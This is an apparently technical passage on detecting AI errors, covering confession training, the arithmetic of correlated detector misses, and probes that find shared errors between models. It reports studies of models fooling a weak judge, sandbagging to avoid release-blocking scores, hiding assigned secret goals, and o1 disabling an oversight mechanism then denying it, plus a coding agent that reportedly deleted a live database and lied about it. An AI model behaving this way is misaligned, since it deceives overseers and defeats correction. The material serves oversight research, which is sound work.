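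A model might learn to deceive the confession judge as well. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually easier than deception. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns a higher expected reward. A false denial in the confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But a model that cheated can point to the exact line where it did so, and the judge can easily check that. If the judge accepts such an admission 90% of the time, admitting earns a higher expected reward than denying.

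OpenAI tested this by training both the model's answers and its confessions with a weak judge that couldn't count words well. The model learned to fool the judge in its answers, so the judge detected fewer violations over time. The confessions became more accurate over the same training, and by the end the model confessed to nearly 100% of its violations.

### What the 4.4% counts

OpenAI reports that the probability of a false negative, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, was 4.4%. A false negative here means that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess. The percentage is a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions, so it doesn't measure how many violations went unconfessed:

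$$P(\text{violated and silent})=P(\text{violated})\times P(\text{silent}\mid\text{violated})$$

A rate of 4.4% means 44 unconfessed violations in 1,000 answers. If the model broke its instructions in 500 of those answers, it failed to confess 8.8% of its violations, but if it broke them in only 100, it failed to confess 44%. The 4.4% figure resembles generalized risk, which counts misses as a share of all cases. To judge how far to trust a clean confession, one that reports no violation, a developer needs to know what share of clean confessions follow a violation. Both rates would change in ordinary use, where violations are probably much less common than in tests meant to provoke them.

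Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. After the training, when the model had misbehaved, it was much more likely to name the instruction it had broken instead of saying it was unsure. Results got worse on tests of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, for example because the prompt warns that a high score will prevent its release. In most of these cases the model admitted giving wrong answers, which a developer would still have found useful, but didn't explicitly say it was trying to avoid the high score.

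### Why confident errors go unconfessed

According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognized its mistake. Confessions are therefore a poor remedy for confident errors. For example, if a model dates an 1849 treaty to 1848 in every sample, it will list "give the correct date" among its instructions and report that it complied. That report is wrong, though it is honest in the sense that it matches the model's own assessment.

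The training doesn't correct this, because the judge has no answer key. The judge can easily check an admission, which points to a specific fault, but to check a claim of full compliance it has to search the whole answer for errors, which can be as hard as the original task. Even a perfect judge would help only partly, because rewarding honest confessions, like rewarding honest confidence levels, can't make a model single out errors it can't tell from its right answers.

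Confessions are more promising for catching deliberate shortcuts, which uncertainty estimates aren't designed to detect. A model that writes false word counts may assign every word a high probability, so its token entropy could be low even though its confession reports the violation.

A model's written reasoning may reveal problems that its confession misses. Barak and colleagues point out that a confession has a fixed structure, so it may not cover problems that nobody thought to ask about. In an early comparison, a monitor often did worse with confessions than with written reasoning, although confessions improved the results in some tests. Many of the tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which isn't the kind of misconduct confessions target.

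It is also uncertain whether confessions draw on privileged access. The confessing model has the same weights as the model that answered and can use the activations from that answer, including any reasoning it didn't write down. Barak and colleagues ask whether this makes it confess more accurately about its own answers than about another model's, but had not tested the idea when they wrote. If it doesn't, a separate model that reads the same conversation might do just as well.

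### Training a model to admit mistakes

A model can also give a false account of actions that are plain in its record. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) cites tests in which OpenAI's o1 model took harmful actions, such as disabling an oversight mechanism, and mostly denied them when asked follow-up questions. It also mentions a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database and lied about it when the user asked.

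The researchers tried to make models more candid with a small amount of training on factual mistakes. They wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and made a short conversation for each answer, 770 in total. In each conversation, the assistant gives the answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies truthfully. They trained GPT-4.1 on both assistant turns, so it learned to make some mistakes as well as to admit them.

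The researchers then gave the model four longer tasks, each with a secret goal in its system prompt. In one, it had to book flights for visitors. It was told to use only American Airlines, even though that airline's flights were far more expensive, and to keep this goal confidential. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had any hidden goals.

Without the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal, so its F1 was 0. After the training, F1 was 0.98, and the model wrongly admitted to a hidden goal in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training. The training also helped with more general questions about honesty or compliance, but less with questions about harm.

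Surprisingly, training a model to admit mistakes about school subjects also made it more likely to disclose secret goals in tasks of up to 150 turns. But the secret goal was written in the model's prompt, so the model could disclose it without introspection. Its replies revealed what it had been told to do, but not whether it had done it. It achieved the secret goal in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task.

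The factual mistakes in the training data have a similar limit. The researchers chose wrong answers in advance for questions that GPT-4.1 could probably answer, so the model had a good chance of recognizing the errors. Training on them makes a model more willing to admit such errors, but gives it no new way to find its own confident mistakes. Teaching it to find those would require examples of them, with the right answers from another source.

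## How much a second detector adds

Developers who suspect that their uncertainty estimate misses errors can add a second detector, such as a failure predictor, a self-report or another model that checks the answers. Reviewers already have the errors that the first detector flagged, so the second detector's value depends on how many of the remaining errors it catches. Even a good one may add little if the two often miss the same errors.

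### The joint miss rate

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of all errors that each detector misses. For each error, set $M_1$ to 1 if the first detector misses it and to 0 otherwise, and define $M_2$ in the same way for the second. The product $M_1M_2$ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation $r$ times the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Therefore

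$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two detectors can't jointly miss more errors than the better one misses alone, so the upper limit is the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$.

In the 10,000-case example, the first detector misses 100 of the 500 errors (20%). Suppose a second detector misses 40% of them. If the two fail independently, both miss 8%, or 40 errors. If $r$ is 0.3, the joint miss rate is $0.08+0.3\times0.4\times0.49$, or about 13.9%, which is 69 errors. At worst, the second detector misses the same 100 errors as the first and adds nothing.

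A test on all 500 errors can't distinguish these cases, because the second detector catches 300 errors in each. When $r$ is 0.3, it catches 269 of the 400 errors that reviewers already have (67%), but only 31 of the 100 that they don't.

A correlation of 0.3 is about half the highest possible value here. The maximum is 0.61 rather than 1 because the detectors have different miss rates, and it occurs when the second detector misses every error that the first one misses.

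A weak second detector whose misses are independent of the first's can be as useful as a strong one whose misses are correlated with them. A second detector that independently misses 60% of errors leaves 60 of the 100 errors that the first missed. One that misses only 20% also leaves 60 if the correlation $r$ between the two detectors' misses is 0.5. Chen proves that with three or more detectors, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all of them fail together.

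### What the extra reviews cost

The second detector also flags correct outputs. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, reviewers have to read 445 of the 8,900 correct accepted cases unnecessarily.

| Error correlation | Errors still missed | Extra errors caught | Extra reviews | Reviews per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 505 | about 8 |
| 0.3 | 69 | 31 | 476 | about 15 |
| 0.61 (the maximum) | 100 | 0 | 445 | – |

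Even with a correlation of 0.3, the second detector needs only about 15 reviews for each error it catches. The first detector needed 2.5, but random checks of accepted cases would need 90, so the second detector is about six times as efficient as random checking. It is worth using if an error is more than about 15 times as bad as a review.

These figures assume that a case goes to review if either detector flags it. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) applies the same rule to robots. It combines a detector of erratic movement with a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is making progress on its task. In one task, the erratic-movement detector alone missed 35% of the cases in which the robot failed to make progress. However, false alarms can add up, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns. Two detectors that each raise false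 alarms on 5% of successful runs could together raise them on up to 10%.

Engineers can instead raise an alarm only when both detectors flag an error. This reduces false alarms but catches fewer failures, and here correlation between the detectors' misses helps. With miss rates of 20% and 40%, both detectors flag 48% of errors if they fail independently and 54% if $r$ is 0.3. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a system that raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned movements are also unusually uncertain. It still predicted 91% of failures, so each signal alone would have caught at least 91% at the same thresholds. Adding the second signal therefore mainly removed false alarms. The researchers recommend raising an alarm on either signal when a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment.

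### Two models that accept the same false claim

Gorbett and colleagues used the same formula to measure how often two language models both accept a false claim. They tested 15 open models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. They read each model's verdict in two ways: from the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether a claim is true, and from a probe on its activations.

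The text answers were biased towards "Yes", so at their usual threshold two models both accepted 30.2% of the false claims. For a fair comparison, the researchers adjusted the threshold until each model accepted as many claims by text answer as by probe. The next table splits the result into the two terms of the formula.

| Verdicts from | Expected if errors were independent | Added by correlation | Both models accept the false claim |
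|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Almost all of the improvement is in the first term. The probes shared fewer errors than the text answers because they made fewer errors. The correlation between their errors was slightly higher, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the text answers. A second type of probe gave a similar result. The comparison favours the probes because the researchers trained them on labelled claims but used no labelled claims for the text answers.

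The split also explains why choosing a model from another family helped so little. With the probes in the table, it lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type of probe, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer should measure it for their own pair. On average, disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

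The models in this study judged fixed claims rather than each other's answers. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model checks another's text, but they did not test this.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring these rates requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues also propose a lower bound, the consistency floor, that doesn't require this. It uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, even if we don't know which. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

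Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim ("larger") and rejects the true one ("smaller"), which is wrong but consistent. The consistency floor is therefore 6%, while the real rate of shared errors is 10%.

No method that uses only the verdicts can detect when both models make the same consistent mistake. If both wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their verdicts are the same as those of two models that are right about a pair in which "larger" is true. Only outside information about the numbers can distinguish the two cases.

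The fraction of shared errors that the floor accounts for therefore depends on how often the models contradict themselves. With the original text answers, it was 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset, largely because the models answered "Yes" too often. After the researchers removed that bias, it was 30% to 78%. For probes, it was 5% to 77%. A low floor can mean that two models share few errors or that they are consistently wrong together.

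The floor is still useful as an easy check, because a high value proves that two models share many errors. But it only works if the claims in each pair are really opposites. If both claims are true, two models that correctly accept both will appear to share an error. Only one of the datasets in the study consisted of claims and their logical negations, while the others used templates or their own labels.

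The floor measures how common shared errors are, but a reviewer also needs to know which accepted claims to check. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' activations to rank the claims that both probes accepted. Its AUROC for picking out false claims was 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.64 on datasets absent from its training, where a version built on the other type of probe reached 0.66. On one dataset, reviewing the top-ranked 10% of claims found 78% of the shared errors when the detector was trained on that dataset, but 38% when it was trained only on the others. In 67 of 428 combinations of model pair and new dataset, the detector ranked claims worse than chance. Some of the decline on new datasets may come from the probes, which the researchers also retrained without the new dataset.

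A simpler score did better on new data. It ranks accepted claims by how close the less certain of the two probes is to its decision threshold. Its AUROC was 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of probe. Computing the score requires no labels beyond those used to train the probes.

A detector that used only the more informative model's activations did slightly better than the joint detector, which used both models' activations. The best ranking, with an AUROC of 0.90, came from stronger probes trained only to separate true claims from false ones. This suggests that developers may gain more from improving one detector than from looking for a special sign of shared error.

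### Different signals on the same answers

Few studies measure an uncertainty estimate, a failure predictor and a self-report on the same cases. Most of the evidence comes from small and mid-sized language models answering questions. For cars and drones, most of the available comparisons test a failure predictor against an uncertainty estimate and don't measure what the two catch together.

Tan and colleagues come closest to the comparison a developer needs, because they tested all three on errors that repeated sampling can't reveal. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two datasets. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked about its own answer, and the probe is a failure predictor.

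| Detector | Errors that vary between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy beats P(True) on errors that vary between samples, but a team that already samples several answers needs a second detector for the repeated errors in the last column. P(True) adds some information on those errors, and a probe adds more, even when it was trained on a different subject. Tan and colleagues combined probes on two models but did not test how many errors all three kinds of detector would catch together.

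In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B about 7,200 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The model rejected 2% of its right answers and 32% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, token probability did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), so it rejected errors with a high token probability about as often as other errors.

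That is roughly what we would see if the two signals failed independently. In the 10,000-case example, an independent self-check with these rates would catch 32 of the 100 misses and trigger 178 needless reviews, or about 7 reviews per error caught. This is better than the stronger second detector does at a correlation of 0.3. The calculation is optimistic if the signals are not independent among the most confident errors, which are the ones that matter here. The self-check would also add less to a rule based on stated confidence, because stated confidence did predict which errors the model would reject (AUROC 0.74).

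A model's stated confidence can add information to repeated sampling. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. It measured how often a model's samples agreed and the model's stated confidence in the majority answer, then took a simple average of the two.

| Subject | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Average of both, 2 samples |
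|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science, engineering and related | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities and related | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Combining sample agreement with stated confidence gave a higher AUROC with two samples than either signal alone with eight. This is probably partly because two samples can only agree or disagree, which leaves many ties that stated confidence can break. But these figures cover all answers, so they don't measure how well stated confidence ranks the answers on which the samples agreed, which are the ones a review rule would accept.

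Combining signals can't help if they contain no information. For Apple's on-device model, Pandey and colleagues combined stated confidence with a measure of hedging in the model's written reasoning. On factual questions, both signals had AUROCs below 0.55, and agreement among five samples beat the combination by 0.19. A signal can also be informative alone but redundant when added to another. Shin and Kim found this for most distance scores added to softmax confidence.

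A larger combination of signals worked well for grading. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used a 20-billion-parameter model to mark school students' science answers as right or wrong, then trained a second model on human grades. The second model's inputs were the grading model's stated confidence, its token probabilities, its agreement across samples, the length of the student's answer, and how often people had given different grades to similar answers. Accuracy was 70.4% with no review. When the system set aside the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the rest was about 90%.

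These percentages imply that 6% of all answers would still be wrong and unreviewed, compared with 29.6% before, so review would catch about 80% of the errors. However, the researchers trained the second model on a random tenth of the same collection of answers, so the test doesn't show how well it would work on a new kind of answer.

A second detector can add little when one is already good. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a detector that removes the most influential words from a question and measures how the model's preference between answers changes. It works best when a misleading association keeps a model from giving a fact it has learned. On questions of this kind about scientists, its AUROC was 0.910, compared with 0.518 for semantic entropy. On school mathematics problems, it reached only 0.747, while a detector based on the model's activations reached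 0.806. Combining detectors of different kinds reached 0.821, only 0.015 above the best single detector.

Combining several detectors of the same kind may not improve detection. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested three groups of language models as detectors, and no group beat the best single model on any measure. The researchers suggest this is because the models' errors were correlated.

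### A test for a second detector

A developer can measure the benefit directly with the following test.

1. Fix the first detector and its threshold, and keep only the cases that it accepts. Choose a random sample of these and establish the correct answers independently of both detectors.
2. Fix the number of extra reviews that the team can afford, such as 300 for every 9,000 accepted cases. Let the second detector choose that share of the sample, and count the errors among its choices.
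3. Give the same number of reviews to the cases that the first detector rated most uncertain among those it accepted. Also compare with a random choice.
4. Repeat the test with whole kinds of failure left out of the second detector's training and threshold setting, one kind at a time.

Teams can easily forget to compare the second detector with a lower threshold on the first. With a correlation of 0.3, the second detector in the example finds 31 errors in 476 extra reviews, while the same number of random checks would find about five. If a lower threshold on the first detector would find 35 errors with the same number of extra reviews, the team doesn't need the second detector.

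The test must also count the failures a team wants to prevent. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted mistakes in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect them. The probes separated problems with planted mistakes from clean ones with AUROCs above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting which mistakes would lead to a wrong final answer. A team that tested only for planted mistakes would greatly overestimate how many wrong answers the probes could stop.

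Shortcuts in the test data can have the same effect. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors of false statements by language models. Four of its six datasets put the correct answer in the prompt, and on one of these, a simple comparison of wording, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.98. On a dataset of freely written answers based on source documents, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57. A team should therefore also run a simple comparison of wording, and distrust a detector that does no better.

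Leaving whole kinds of failure out of the tuning data, then testing on them, helps show whether a detector works only on the kinds it was tuned for. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another, even if the detector needs no labelled examples, because its settings may still suit only the first dataset. For a car, a team could leave out all failures in snow. For a language model, it could leave out a subject or a type of mistake, such as misconceptions that the model repeats in every sample. This last test is especially important for confessions, since most of the failures they missed involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't recognized.

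The main obstacle to measuring how much a second detector adds is having too few labelled cases. If a test set contains 100 errors that the first detector missed and the second catches 31, the 95% interval for the second detector's catch rate on these errors runs from about 23% to 41%. If it catches 6 of 20, the interval runs from about 15% to 52%, which is too wide to distinguish a useful detector from a poor one. At the error rate in the example, finding 100 such errors requires checking about 9,000 accepted cases, so a team that can't check that many may have to sample more heavily from groups where it expects errors.
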